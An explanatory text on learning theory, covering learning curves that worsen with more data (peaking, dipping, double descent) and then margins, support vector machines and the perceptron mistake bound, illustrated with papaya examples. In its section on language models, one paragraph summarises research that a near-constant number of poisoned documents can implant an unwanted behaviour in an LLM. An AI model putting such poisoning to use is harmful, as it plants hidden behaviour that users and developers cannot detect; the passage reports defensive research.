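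The trouble arises because a new example adds little when n is close to p. Each papaya can be pictured as an arrow in 100 dimensions. Part of a new papaya's arrow is a combination of the stored examples' arrows, and only the remainder, u, points in a new direction. To close the gap between its current prediction and the new label, the learner can change its weights only along u, because any other change would undo its perfect fit to the stored examples. The size of the change is therefore the gap divided by the length of u.

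With 50 stored examples, u has a length of about 7, so the weights change by about a seventh of the gap. With 99 stored examples, only one new direction is left, and the length of u is the absolute value of a single standard normal variable. About 8% of the time this length is below 0.1, and the weights then move by more than ten times the gap. Since part of the gap is noise, this moves the weights far from their true values. The average of 1/u² is infinite, and so is the expected risk, although a typical sample of 100 gives a large but finite risk. Beyond 100 examples, no set of weights can fit every label, and the noise in different examples starts to cancel out.

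Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, describes the same process as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the learned weights over all samples, and variance is the error from their scatter around that average. As the sample grows from 50 to 90 examples, the bias in the sweetness task falls from 0.25 to 0.01, but the variance rises from 1.27 to 10.09.

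Nakkiran's own example has 1,000 features and much less noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The curve falls at first, but by Belkin and colleagues' formula the excess risk then rises from 0.19 at 900 examples to 1.11 at 990, before dropping to 0.10 at 1,100. Researchers call this pattern of a fall, a peak and a second fall sample-wise double descent. The older term is peaking, and Loog and Viering trace the first observation, in a linear classifier, to 1989. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports the same peak in several kinds of modern neural network trained without early stopping or regularisation, including transformers, the design behind most language models.

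Regularisation, in this case, means a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression minimises the squared error on the sample plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a tiny u can no longer force a huge change. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that with independent normal features the best λ is p times the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared true weights. That is 100 in the sweetness task, whatever the sample size. At this λ the expected excess risk is the average over samples of

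1/(s₁² + 100) + 1/(s₂² + 100) + … + 1/(s₁₀₀² + 100).

The numbers s₁ to s₁₀₀ are the singular values of the data table, which measure how strongly the sample varies along each of 100 perpendicular directions. With no data they are all zero and the sum is 1. Adding a row to the data table never lowers its kth largest singular value, for any k, so no term in the sum can grow and the curve can't rise. The last column of the table above comes from a large-p approximation to this average, (√(a² + 4) − a)/2 with a = n/p.

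The proof needs independent normal features. Patil and Du (2023) extended the result to correlated features in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, for the limiting risk as n and p grow in proportion. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) found that the error of tuned ridge regression on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fell steadily as the number of training examples grew from 25 to 200, even when the test images came from a different distribution.

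Tuning λ does not always keep the learning curve from rising. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a task, with non-normal features and noise whose size depends on the input, on which even the best λ gives a rising curve. In practice, the learner also has to estimate the best λ, since it depends on the unknown noise and weights. Viering and Loog warn in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) that performance near the peak is very sensitive to the choice of λ. They also mention experiments in which the learning curve of the support vector machine, which looks for the separating plane with the largest margin, had no peak.

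### Dipping

After a peak, the risk falls again once n is well past p. On some tasks, though, the risk rises and stays up, so the learner does better with a small sample than with infinite data. Marco Loog and Robert Duin named this "dipping" in 2012.

Viering and Loog describe an example with one input feature and two classes, where a linear classifier only chooses a cut-off and which class goes on each side. A sample with one point from each class can produce the best possible cut-off. With more data, the cut-off settles near zero, where the error is higher. Support vector machines, logistic regression and other well-known linear classifiers all dip on this task.

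A version with round numbers uses four equally common grades of softness. Grades 1 and 3 are always unripe, and grades 2 and 4 are always ripe. The best cut-offs classify either grades 2 and above or only grade 4 as ripe, and each misclassifies one grade, a risk of 1/4. A cut-off of 2.5 misclassifies grades 2 and 3, a risk of 1/2.

The learner codes ripe as +1 and unripe as −1, fits a straight line by least squares, and calls a papaya ripe where the line is above zero. If the sample has one ripe and one unripe papaya, there are four equally likely cases:

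| Unripe papaya | Ripe papaya | Rule learned | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Ripe above 1.5 | 1/4 |
| Grade 1 | Grade 4 | Ripe above 2.5 | 1/2 |
| Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Ripe above 3.5 | 1/4 |
| Grade 3 | Grade 2 | Ripe below 2.5 | 1/2 |

The expected risk with these two papayas is 3/8. With thousands of papayas, the fitted line is very close to 0.4 × (grade − 2.5), so the cut-off is 2.5 and the risk is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

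More data hurts here because the learner minimises squared error while the shopper counts wrong labels. The line that crosses zero at 2.5 has an average squared error of 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the best line that crosses at 1.5. The largest error of the line crossing at 1.5 is at grade 3, where it predicts 0.33 and the label is −1. Keeping that error down makes the line so flat that it predicts only −0.11 for grade 1. Least squares therefore selects the line crossing at 2.5 more reliably as the sample grows, while a small sample sometimes leads to a different line by chance.

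Dipping requires both a class that lacks the correct rule and a training loss that differs from the evaluation loss. A learner that minimised the number of wrong labels would end up with an error of 1/4, and one whose class could represent all four grades would end up at zero. But finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is often computationally hard, so practitioners routinely minimise a smoother substitute. Loog and Viering cite a 2012 result by Shai Ben-David and others, who built tasks on which every linear classifier trained with a convex substitute loss (one with a single valley, like squared error) converges to the worst possible linear rule, with an error close to 1.

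Similar effects occur outside constructed tasks. Loog and Viering give the example of negative transfer, in which training on extra data from a related task makes a predictor worse at the task of interest. They also note that active learners, which choose the examples to be labelled, often perform best before they have used the whole data set. This is relevant to deliberately dropping examples.

### Empirical risk minimisation can get worse too

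*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) proves that a learner can get worse with more data even when it is trained to minimise the same loss on which it is evaluated.

One of their tasks has a single feature and two possible inputs. The common input is x = 0.1, and the rare one, x = 1, has probability 0.00001. The label is 1 for both. The learner fits a line through the origin by least squares, so it chooses only a slope. A slope of 10 fits the common input perfectly, and a slope of 1 fits the rare one.

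If the sample contains no rare input, the slope is 10. The predictor then errs only on rare inputs, where it predicts 10 instead of 1, and its risk is 81 × 0.00001 = 0.00081. If the sample contains one rare input, that point pulls the line away from the common ones. The squared error on the common input becomes

0.81 / (1 + 0.01(n − 1))².

This is 0.81 at n = 1 and 0.20 at n = 100, so extra common inputs repair the damage, but slowly. The chance that a sample contains a rare input grows in proportion to n. Up to about 100 examples, that chance grows faster than the damage shrinks, so the expected risk rises 24%, from 0.00082 at n = 1 to 0.00101 at n = 100. It then falls to about 0.00088 at n = 1,000.

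The learner has one parameter, so a peak at n = 100 does not come from the sample size matching the number of features. Moving the common input closer to zero moves the peak to larger samples. With the common input at x = 0.01, the peak comes near n = 10,000 if the other input is rare enough. For every sample size there is a task of this kind on which the next example raises the expected risk. Loog and colleagues prove the same for estimating the variance of a normal distribution, and for linear models without an intercept under absolute loss and under the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. The risk can also rise in models with an intercept, as it does in one of their experiments.

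Absolute loss can make the learning curve get worse repeatedly. Take the same two inputs, but let the one at x = 1 have a probability of 0.1. The learner minimises the sum of the absolute errors, and the best slope is either 1 or 10. It is 1 when the inputs at x = 1 make up at least one eleventh of the sample. With 11 examples, one such input is enough, and the probability of having at least one is 0.69. With 12 examples, two are needed, and the probability of having at least two is 0.34. Slope 1 has a lower risk than slope 10 (0.81 against 0.90), so the twelfth example raises the expected risk from 0.838 to 0.869. The same thing happens each time n passes a multiple of 11. *Explaining two strange learning curves* (Chen, Loog and Krijthe, 2022) traces the repeated jumps to the fact that the learner can reach only two solutions.

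Regularisation can make the learning curve worse in these cases. Loog and colleagues show a task on which plain least squares has a monotone curve, but adding a small ridge penalty that shrinks with n causes a rise in the curve.

### A perfect starting guess

A prior can have the same effect as a penalty. For example, suppose a learner has to give a probability for heads on a fair coin without knowing that the coin is fair. It starts with all possible biases equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, so after k heads in n flips, its probability for heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Its loss is the log loss, this time with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

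Before the first flip, the learner's probability is 1/2. This is correct, and the expected loss is ln 2 = 0.693, the lowest possible. After one flip, its probability for the side that came up is 2/3. The next flip is still fair, so the expected loss is

½ ln(3/2) + ½ ln 3 = 0.752.

The expected loss is 0.765 after two flips and 0.732 after ten, and it falls back to 0.698 after a hundred. Loog and Viering attribute the example to Peter Grünwald and Wojciech Kotłowski, and a similar one works for almost any Bayesian estimate.

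The loss rises even though the learner made no mistake, because its starting guess happened to be right and any response to data could only move it away. If a coin were first picked at random, with every bias equally likely, and the learner then saw its flips, the average loss over coins would never rise. This guarantee covers only the average over tasks, so the learning curve for a single task can still get worse.

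### How often it happens on real data

Practitioners often dismiss the examples so far because they are artificial. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built the largest test on ordinary data, the Learning Curves Database 1.1 (*LCDB 1.1*), from tables of data like those that businesses and laboratories collect. The full database covers 265 data sets, and the main analysis uses 72 of them, from a collection whose curators had removed data sets that were too easy.

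Yan and colleagues trained more than twenty standard learners on samples of increasing size, starting at 16 examples with eight sizes per doubling, and repeated this on 25 splits of the data. They counted a curve as non-monotone only if the error rate was significantly higher on a larger sample than on a smaller one, at a 5% level corrected for the number of pairs compared. They also looked for violations of convexity, where the curve fails to show diminishing returns.

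| Behaviour, without rescaling the features | Share of curves |
| --- | --- |
| Non-monotone or non-convex ("ill-behaved") | 14.3% |
| Non-monotone | 11.1% |
| Dipping | 7.1% |
| Peaking | 4.4% |

The 14.3% figure includes some curves that fall throughout but not at a steadily slowing pace, so 11.1% is the better estimate of how often more data hurt. The test could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, although the correction makes it cautious. An earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many sample sizes, had led its makers to conclude that the large majority of curves behave well. Under the new analysis, 8.1% of its curves are ill-behaved.

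The problem is concentrated in certain learners.

| Learner | Ill-behaved curves |
| --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.8% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Linear support vector machine | 5.7% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Linear discriminant analysis is closely related to least squares, and its learning curve peaks where the number of examples is about equal to the number of features, as the theory predicts. The sigmoid support vector machine's curves mostly show dips. Rescaling every feature to the same mean and spread fixed most of the neural network's ill-behaved curves, but it changed little for most learners, and the overall share of ill-behaved curves fell only to 11.2%.

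Yan and colleagues ran the learners with the default settings of a popular software package, so their figures are good evidence about learners as many people run them but weak evidence about learners tuned by an expert. The ridge results suggest that peaking can disappear when the strength of the penalty suits the data. Viering and Loog recommend tuning again at every sample size, since the best settings can depend strongly on n. Yan and colleagues accept that they have not shown that the effects survive tuning. They leave that to future work because the untuned runs already took 600,000 hours of processor time, and they argue that the defaults are reasonable values on which a community of users has settled. Dipping is also hard to establish from a finite table, since a curve that is rising at its end might fall again with more rows.

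### Learners that never get worse

A cautious user can keep the old model until the new one has been shown to be better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) presents an algorithm for this. As each batch of data arrives, the algorithm sets part of it aside, trains a new model on the rest together with all earlier data, and compares the old and new models on the part it set aside. It switches to the new model only if a statistical test favours it.

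If the test errs with probability at most α in each round, a whole run of n rounds is monotone with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. For α = 0.05 and 40 rounds, that guarantees only 13%. In practice the algorithm did far better, with fewer than 1% of its decisions on MNIST making the model worse. But if the batches are small, the test may never have enough evidence to approve a switch, and the algorithm then gets stuck with an old model.

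Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured in 1996 that no universally consistent classifier has a monotone learning curve on every task. Vladimir Pestov disproved this for two labels in 2021. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) showed how to convert any classification learner into one that is monotone on every task. As a result, every PAC-learnable class has a monotone learner that still satisfies the agnostic PAC guarantee.

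Bousquet and colleagues also compare models trained on longer and longer parts of the sample. Any comparison based on finite data sometimes picks the worse model, and if the old model is better, even a small chance of switching raises the expected risk. They therefore make the old model slightly worse on purpose by flipping some of its predictions at random, and they flip fewer as the sample grows. Suppose a classifier has a risk of 0.20. Flipping 10% of its predictions raises the risk to 0.26, and flipping 5% raises it to 0.23. Moving from 10% to 5% lowers the risk by 0.03, which can offset the risk added by an occasional wrong switch.

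Random flips would improve a classifier that is wrong more than half the time, so the method first picks whichever of the classifier and its opposite makes fewer errors on fresh examples. This keeps the expected risk at or below 1/2, so the flips have the intended effect.

The converted learner's curve never rises, and in theory the conversion worsens performance only modestly. With n examples, the converted learner's expected risk is at most that of the original learner at some sample size between about n/30 and n, plus a term of order √(log n / n). In the worst case, the user could thus lose the benefit of most of the data. The theorem covers classification error rates, and Loog and Viering list the corresponding question for regression as open.

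A learner can have a monotone curve and still learn poorly. Loog and colleagues point out that the memoriser of the first section, with a majority vote among repeated inputs, has a monotone curve on every task. But on papayas described by 60 yes-or-no answers, its risk would barely fall. ERM over a class with a finite VC dimension has a finite sample complexity, but its curve can go up.

### Language models

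The learning curves that matter most commercially, those of large neural networks, appear to improve steadily with more data. *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) reports that their error falls as a power law in the amount of data, the size of the model and the computing budget, with exponents that hold over five to six orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor. These curves are measured at much more widely spaced points than those in LCDB 1.1, as Yan and colleagues note, so a narrow bump could fall between two measurements.

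Developers plan with scaling curves that mostly measure how well a model predicts text, which is also the training objective in pretraining, the long first stage of training. But people use the model after a second stage, fine-tuning, and judge it by other measures. This mismatch between the training objective and the measures used to judge the model is one of the conditions for dipping.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Jacob Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. One was pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and the other on 3 trillion. After the same fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. Springer and colleagues attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining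 goes on, so that fine-tuning disturbs more of what the model had learned. The model is tiny by current standards, and the result does not show at what point, if any, extra pretraining would lower the scores of a much larger one.

Extra clean data can also fail to dilute the effect of harmful examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the number of harmful documents needed to implant an unwanted behaviour hardly changed as the amount of clean training data grew. The proportion of harmful documents was therefore a poor guide to the risk.

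## The margin of a separable data set

Worst-case sample sizes for linear classifiers have to cover tasks on which some points lie very close to every separating hyperplane. The margin measures the gap between the two classes in a particular data set. It is a single number computed from the labelled examples, which makes it tempting to use as a measure of data quality.

### From a hyperplane to a margin

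Suppose the shopper takes two measurements of each papaya, x₁ and x₂, relative to a standard fruit, so that either can be negative. Two ripe papayas measure (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two unripe ones measure (0, 1) and (0, −1). The label y is now +1 for ripe and −1 for unripe, which shortens the formulas.

A hyperplane is the set of points x where w·x + b = 0. Here w is a list of weights, one for each feature, b is a number, and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all the features. With two features a hyperplane is a line, and with three it is a plane. The classifier predicts "ripe" where w·x + b is positive. A data set is linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the ripe points on its positive side and all the unripe ones on its negative side.

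The line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 separates the four papayas, with w = (2, 1) and b = −2. The functional margin of a labelled point is

y(w·x + b).

It is positive when the classifier labels the point correctly. For the papaya at (2, −1) it is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. But Ng (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, points out that doubling both w and b doubles every functional margin without changing the line or any prediction. The geometric margin avoids this by dividing by the length of w, which is ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + …):

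y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖.

This is the distance from the point to the hyperplane, with a minus sign if the point is on the wrong side. If we move a distance d from a point x on the positive side straight towards the hyperplane, we end at x − d·w/‖w‖, because w/‖w‖ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the hyperplane. That endpoint is on the hyperplane if w·x − d‖w‖ + b = 0, which gives d = (w·x + b)/‖w‖. For the papaya at (2, −1), ‖w‖ is √5 and d is 0.447. The endpoint is (1.6, −1.2), which is on the line because 2 × 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.

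The margin of a data set relative to one hyperplane is the smallest geometric margin of any of its points.

| Papaya | Label | Functional margin, 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 | Geometric margin, 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 | Geometric margin, x₁ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | +1 | 3 | 1.342 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | +1 | 1 | 0.447 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.447 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 3 | 1.342 | 1 |
| Smallest | | 1 | 0.447 | 1 |

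The margin γ of the data set is the largest such value over all separating hyperplanes. For these four papayas, γ = 1, and the line x₁ = 1 is the maximum-margin hyperplane. A measurement error smaller than γ cannot move any of the four papayas across this line.

Authors use these terms differently. Burges's tutorial on support vector machines and Stanford's *Support vector machines* use "margin" for the full width of the empty band, 2γ, which is 2 in this example. Oh's *Perceptron and SVM* uses "functional margin" for what most authors call the geometric margin. Confusing γ with 2γ changes any bound that contains γ² by a factor of four.

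### Half the distance between the classes

The margin γ is defined by the best of infinitely many hyperplanes, but we can find it without trying them all. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The convex hull of the two ripe papayas is the line segment between them. Crisp and Burges note in *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* that the best hyperplane bisects the shortest line joining the convex hulls of the two classes. So γ is half the distance between the hulls.

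The first part of the proof shows that no hyperplane has a margin larger than half the distance between the hulls. If every ripe point is at least a distance m from a hyperplane on the positive side, so is every weighted average of ripe points, because its signed distance is the same weighted average of theirs. The same holds for the unripe points on the negative side, so the hulls are at least 2m apart.

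Second, one hyperplane reaches this limit. Let p and q be the closest points of the two hulls, with p in the ripe hull, and take the hyperplane that bisects the segment from p to q at a right angle. Suppose some ripe point z were closer to this hyperplane than p is, or on its wrong side. The segment from p to z lies inside the ripe hull, and its points near p would be closer to q than p is. This contradicts the choice of p, so no such z exists. The same argument covers the unripe points.

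In the example, the hulls are two vertical segments at x₁ = 2 and x₁ = 0. They are 2 apart, so γ = 1.

### The optimisation problem and the support vectors

With many features, a computer has to search for the hyperplane. Since rescaling w and b changes nothing, we can choose the scale that makes the smallest functional margin equal to 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximising it means making w as short as possible:

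minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

This is the hard-margin problem. It has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, a form that standard software solves efficiently.

We can solve it by hand for the four papayas. The constraint for (2, 1) is 2w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 1, and the one for (0, 1) is −w₂ − b ≥ 1. Adding them gives w₁ ≥ 1, so ‖w‖ is at least 1. The weights w = (1, 0) with b = −1 satisfy all four constraints and have length exactly 1, so the line x₁ = 1 has the largest margin.

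The examples whose constraints hold with equality are the support vectors. They are the points closest to the maximum-margin hyperplane, and Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, show that its weights are a combination of these points alone:

w = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + … + αₙyₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are now whole examples and αᵢ is zero for every example that is not a support vector. As Burges observes, one could delete all the other examples, or move them around outside the band, and training would return the same hyperplane.

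### A fifth papaya

Adding a ripe papaya at (1.2, 0) turns the ripe hull into a triangle with a corner pointing at the unripe papayas. The shortest distance between the hulls falls to 1.2, so γ falls to 0.6 and the best line moves to x₁ = 0.6. The support vectors are the new papaya, with α = 1.39, and the two unripe ones, with α = 0.69 each. The ripe papayas at (2, 1) and (2, −1) no longer affect the line.

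Multiplying every measurement by ten multiplies the margin γ by ten but makes the data no easier to separate. Carnegie Mellon's *Linear Classifiers and the Perceptron Algorithm* (2009) therefore compares γ with R, the distance from the origin to the farthest point. The normalised margin is γ/R. Theorems about large margins usually use the inverse square of this ratio, (R/γ)², which limits the number of mistakes a simple learner makes.

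Moving the origin changes R but not γ. If we place the origin on the separating line where R is smallest, the four papayas are each √2 away, so (R/γ)² = 2. With the fifth papaya, the origin moves to (0.6, 0), R² is 2.96 and γ² is 0.36, so (R/γ)² rises to about 8.2. The normalised margin γ/R falls from 0.71 to 0.35. If we instead measured R from the centre of the smallest circle around the five points, (R/γ)² would be about 5.6, so figures from different authors may not be comparable.

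### The margin as a quality signal

Adding examples can never raise γ. For any hyperplane, an extra point can only lower the smallest distance or leave it unchanged, so the largest of these smallest distances can't rise. Cortes and Vapnik see the separation between the classes shrink as their training method adds the data in portions.

Deleting examples can therefore raise the margin, whether or not it improves the classifier. If we delete the fifth papaya, γ goes back from 0.6 to 1. If we keep only the papayas at (2, 1) and (0, −1), it rises to 1.41, the highest value that any ripe and unripe pair among the five can give. But the line that achieves this margin, x₁ + x₂ = 1, passes through two of the papayas we deleted, (2, −1) and (0, 1). Ranking data sets by margin would still place this pair above the full set of five.

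The margin can also shrink while the classifier improves. Suppose papayas are spread evenly over softness values from 0 to 1 and are ripe above 0.5. With n papayas, the nearest one on each side of 0.5 is typically about 1/n away, so γ is about 1/n. The maximum-margin cut-off lies halfway between those two papayas, and its expected risk is about 1/(2n). Going from 100 papayas to 10,000 therefore cuts γ from about 0.01 to 0.0001 and the expected risk from about 0.005 to 0.00005. If there were a real gap in softness between ripe and unripe fruit, γ would instead fall towards half the width of that gap.

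Because γ is a minimum, a few points determine it. If the fifth papaya were at (a, 0), with a between 0 and 2, γ would be a/2, so that one papaya could set the margin anywhere between 0 and 1 while the other four stayed the same. Ng illustrates the same weakness with a single outlier that makes the boundary swing dramatically and leaves a much smaller margin.

The scaling of the features matters too, because dividing by R corrects for a change of units that affects all features equally, but not for a change in only one of them. If we record x₁ for the four original papayas in a unit ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold and (R/γ)² falls from 2 to 1.01. With a unit ten times larger, it rises to 101. Rescaling can also move the best line. For the pair (2, 1) and (0, −1), multiplying x₁ by ten changes the best line from x₁ + x₂ = 1 to 100x₁ + x₂ = 100 in the original units. The new line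 classifies all five papayas correctly. According to Stanford's page, features from different sources may need careful rescaling.

Choosing different features has an even larger effect. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David take the whole numbers from −10 to 10 and label those with |x| > 2 as +1 and the rest as −1. No single cut-off separates the classes, so the margin does not exist. If we add x² as a second feature, a line can separate them, and the largest margin is 2.5, given by the line x² = 6.5. The normalised margin is only 0.027, because the farthest points are about 94 from that line.

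A single label can make the margin undefined. Suppose someone records an unripe papaya at (2, 0), halfway between the ripe ones at (2, 1) and (2, −1). Any hyperplane with both ripe papayas on its positive side also has their midpoint on that side, so no hyperplane can separate the classes, and the hard-margin problem has no solution. This would happen even if a line perfectly separated 10,000 other papayas. But with enough features, even random labels can be separable, so the existence of a margin proves little by itself.

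### The soft margin

The usual remedy for outliers and wrong labels is to let examples violate the constraints at a price. Since minimising the number of errors is computationally hard, Cortes and Vapnik penalise the total size of the violations instead. In its most common form, the soft-margin problem is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ), subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

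The slack ξᵢ is zero for an example on or outside its edge of the band. It is between 0 and 1 for an example inside the band but on the right side of the hyperplane, and above 1 for a misclassified one. The total slack is therefore at least the number of training errors.

The user chooses C, the penalty per unit of slack. For the five papayas with C = 0.5, the line x₁ = 1 has a slack of 0.8 for the papaya at (1.2, 0), so the objective to be minimized is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The hard-margin line x₁ = 0.6 has no slack but a longer weight vector, and its objective is 1.39. The soft-margin solution is therefore the line x₁ = 1, with a half-width of 1, the same as without the fifth papaya. At C = 10 the objectives are 8.5 and 1.39, so the hard-margin line is the solution. The solution changes because none of the weights α may exceed C. The hard-margin solution needs an α of 1.39 for the fifth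 papaya, so it is optimal only if C is at least that large.

The method also handles the wrong label. When the unripe papaya at (2, 0) is added to the original four, the soft-margin line is x₁ = 1 for every C of at least 0.5. This line misclassifies the added papaya, with a slack of 2, and still classifies the other four correctly.

The half-width 1/‖w‖ now depends on the user's choice of C as well as on the data. For the five papayas it is 1 at C = 0.5 and 0.6 at C = 2. Values of C from different authors are not directly comparable, because Bloch (2020), in *Perceptron Learning Algorithm*, divides the total slack by the number of examples and Ng does not.

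Crisp and Burges describe a variant in which the user sets a number ν between 0 and 1 instead of C, and at most a fraction ν of the examples can have positive slack. The method separates reduced versions of the two hulls, which contain only averages in which no example's weight exceeds a limit. For the five papayas, ν = 0.8 limits each weight to one half. The papaya at (1.2, 0) can make up at most half of any ripe average, so the ripe hull now starts at x₁ = 1.6. The unripe hull shrinks to its midpoint (0, 0), and half the distance between the hulls grows from 0.6 to 0.8. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* proves that separating such reduced hulls is equivalent to solving the soft-margin problem with suitable parameters.

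### The margin distribution

The margin distribution of a fixed classifier gives the share of examples with a geometric margin below θ, for every distance θ. It describes all the points, not just the worst one.

| Papaya | Line x₁ = 0.6 | Line x₁ = 1 | Line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 1.342 |
| (2, −1) | 1.4 | 1 | 0.447 |
| (0, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.447 |
| (0, −1) | 0.6 | 1 | 1.342 |
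| (1.2, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.179 |
| Smallest | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.179 |
| Median | 0.6 | 1 | 0.447 |

The lines x₁ = 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 are almost equally poor when judged by their smallest margins. The full columns show that x₁ = 1 is far from every papaya except one, while the tilted line is close to three of the five.

A wrong label has little effect on this distribution. If the classifier stays the same, one wrong label among 10,000 papayas changes the share of margins below any θ by at most 0.0001, but it can make the smallest margin negative. The distribution can include negative margins, so it also exists for data that no hyperplane separates.

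The distribution of margins still depends on the scaling of the features and on the chosen classifier. Easy examples can also inflate the average margin. If we add a ripe papaya at (10, 0), the best line is still x₁ = 0.6 and γ is still 0.6, but the average margin for that line rises from 0.92 to 2.33.

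## What a large margin guarantees

When the margin γ is large relative to the radius R of the data, the perceptron, a simple learner, makes only a few mistakes. This limit on mistakes gives a sufficient sample size that does not depend on the number of features. Later theorems give similar guarantees for every linear classifier.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. It goes through the examples one at a time and keeps a list of weights w, which are all zero at the start. It predicts "ripe" if w·x is positive and "unripe" if w·x is negative, and then looks at the label y, which is +1 or −1. If the prediction was right, w stays the same. If it was wrong, or if w·x was exactly zero, the perceptron replaces w with

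w + yx.

So it adds the measurements of a ripe papaya that it got wrong, and subtracts those of an unripe one.

The update adds ‖x‖² to the score y(w·x) of that papaya, which improves the prediction for it, but the update may also lower the scores of others. Scarlett (2021), in *The Perceptron Algorithm*, asks whether the weights could therefore go back and forth indefinitely, which is impossible if the data have a positive margin.

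The perceptron's hyperplane, w·x = 0, always passes through the origin. We can put the origin on the best line for the four papayas of the previous section, so that the ripe ones are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the unripe ones at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first papaya has a score of zero, which counts as a mistake and makes w = (1, 1). The second also has a score of zero, and w becomes (2, 0). These weights classify all four papayas correctly, after two mistakes.

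If we don't know where the best hyperplane lies, we can give every example an extra feature that always equals R. The weight on this feature then replaces the offset b. This increases the mistake bound that follows by at most a factor of four.

### At most (R/γ)² mistakes

Block and Novikoff proved the central theorem in 1962. Suppose that every example lies within a distance R of the origin, and that some hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with a margin of γ. Then the perceptron makes at most

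(R/γ)²

mistakes, however many examples there are and in whatever order they arrive.

The proof tracks two quantities as the mistakes accumulate. Let w* be the weight vector of the separating hyperplane, scaled to length 1, so that y(w*·x) is at least γ for every example (x, y).

1. Each mistake adds yx to w, so it raises w*·w by at least γ. After M mistakes, w*·w is at least Mγ.
2. Each mistake changes ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + 2y(w·x) + ‖x‖². The middle term is zero or negative, because the perceptron updates only when y(w·x) is not positive. So ‖w‖² grows by at most R² each time, and after M mistakes ‖w‖ is at most R√M.
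3. Since w* has length 1, w*·w cannot exceed ‖w‖. Hence Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

For the four papayas, R² is 2 and γ is 1, so the bound is 2, which is the number of mistakes the perceptron made above. Adding the fifth papaya raises the bound to about 8.2, but the perceptron still makes only two mistakes if it processes the papayas in the order of the earlier tables.

In *Proof of the Perceptron Mistake Lemma*, Kakade bounds the number of mistakes by tracking the distance between the perceptron's weights w, which start at zero, and the separator. If we scale the data so that the longest example has length R = 1, and scale the separator so that its smallest functional margin is 1, the separator has length 1/γ. The squared distance therefore starts at 1/γ². Each mistake lowers it by at least 1, and it can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/γ² mistakes.

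The number of features p does not appear in either proof. To see how unusual that is, compare the halving algorithm, which Kakade describes in *Mistake Bound Model, Halving Algorithm, Linear Classifiers, & Perceptron*. It starts with a finite list of classifiers, predicts by majority vote, and after each example deletes the classifiers that were wrong. Every mistake removes at least half the list. For linear classifiers with weights on a fine enough grid, this gives at most

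p log₂(4pR/γ + 1)

mistakes, with 4pR/γ rounded up. If γ/R = 0.1, the halving algorithm makes at most 12 mistakes with two features, but the bound rises to about 25 million with a million features. The perceptron's bound is 100 in both cases.

Real data are often not separable. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, survey versions of the theorem that allow for this. Choose any hyperplane through the origin and any target distance ρ. For each example that falls short of ρ, measure the shortfall in units of ρ, and let T be the total over the examples on which the perceptron updates. Then the number of mistakes M satisfies

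M ≤ T + (R/ρ)√M.

With ρ/R = 0.1 and no shortfall, the bound is again 100. If one papaya lies at a distance R on the wrong side, perhaps because it is mislabeled, its shortfall is 11 and the bound rises to 121.

### From mistakes to a sample size

The mistake bound counts errors on a given sequence of examples. To draw conclusions about new papayas, we need to assume that the examples are independent draws from one task. The following argument dates back to at least 1974, when Vapnik and Chervonenkis published it, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves a version of it for the perceptron.

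We draw n + 1 papayas, leave one out, and run the perceptron over the other n repeatedly until it completes a pass without a mistake. We then test it on the one left out. Since all n + 1 are draws from the same task, any of them could equally well have been the test papaya. The expected risk after n examples is therefore the expected share of the n + 1 papayas that the perceptron gets wrong when each is left out in turn.

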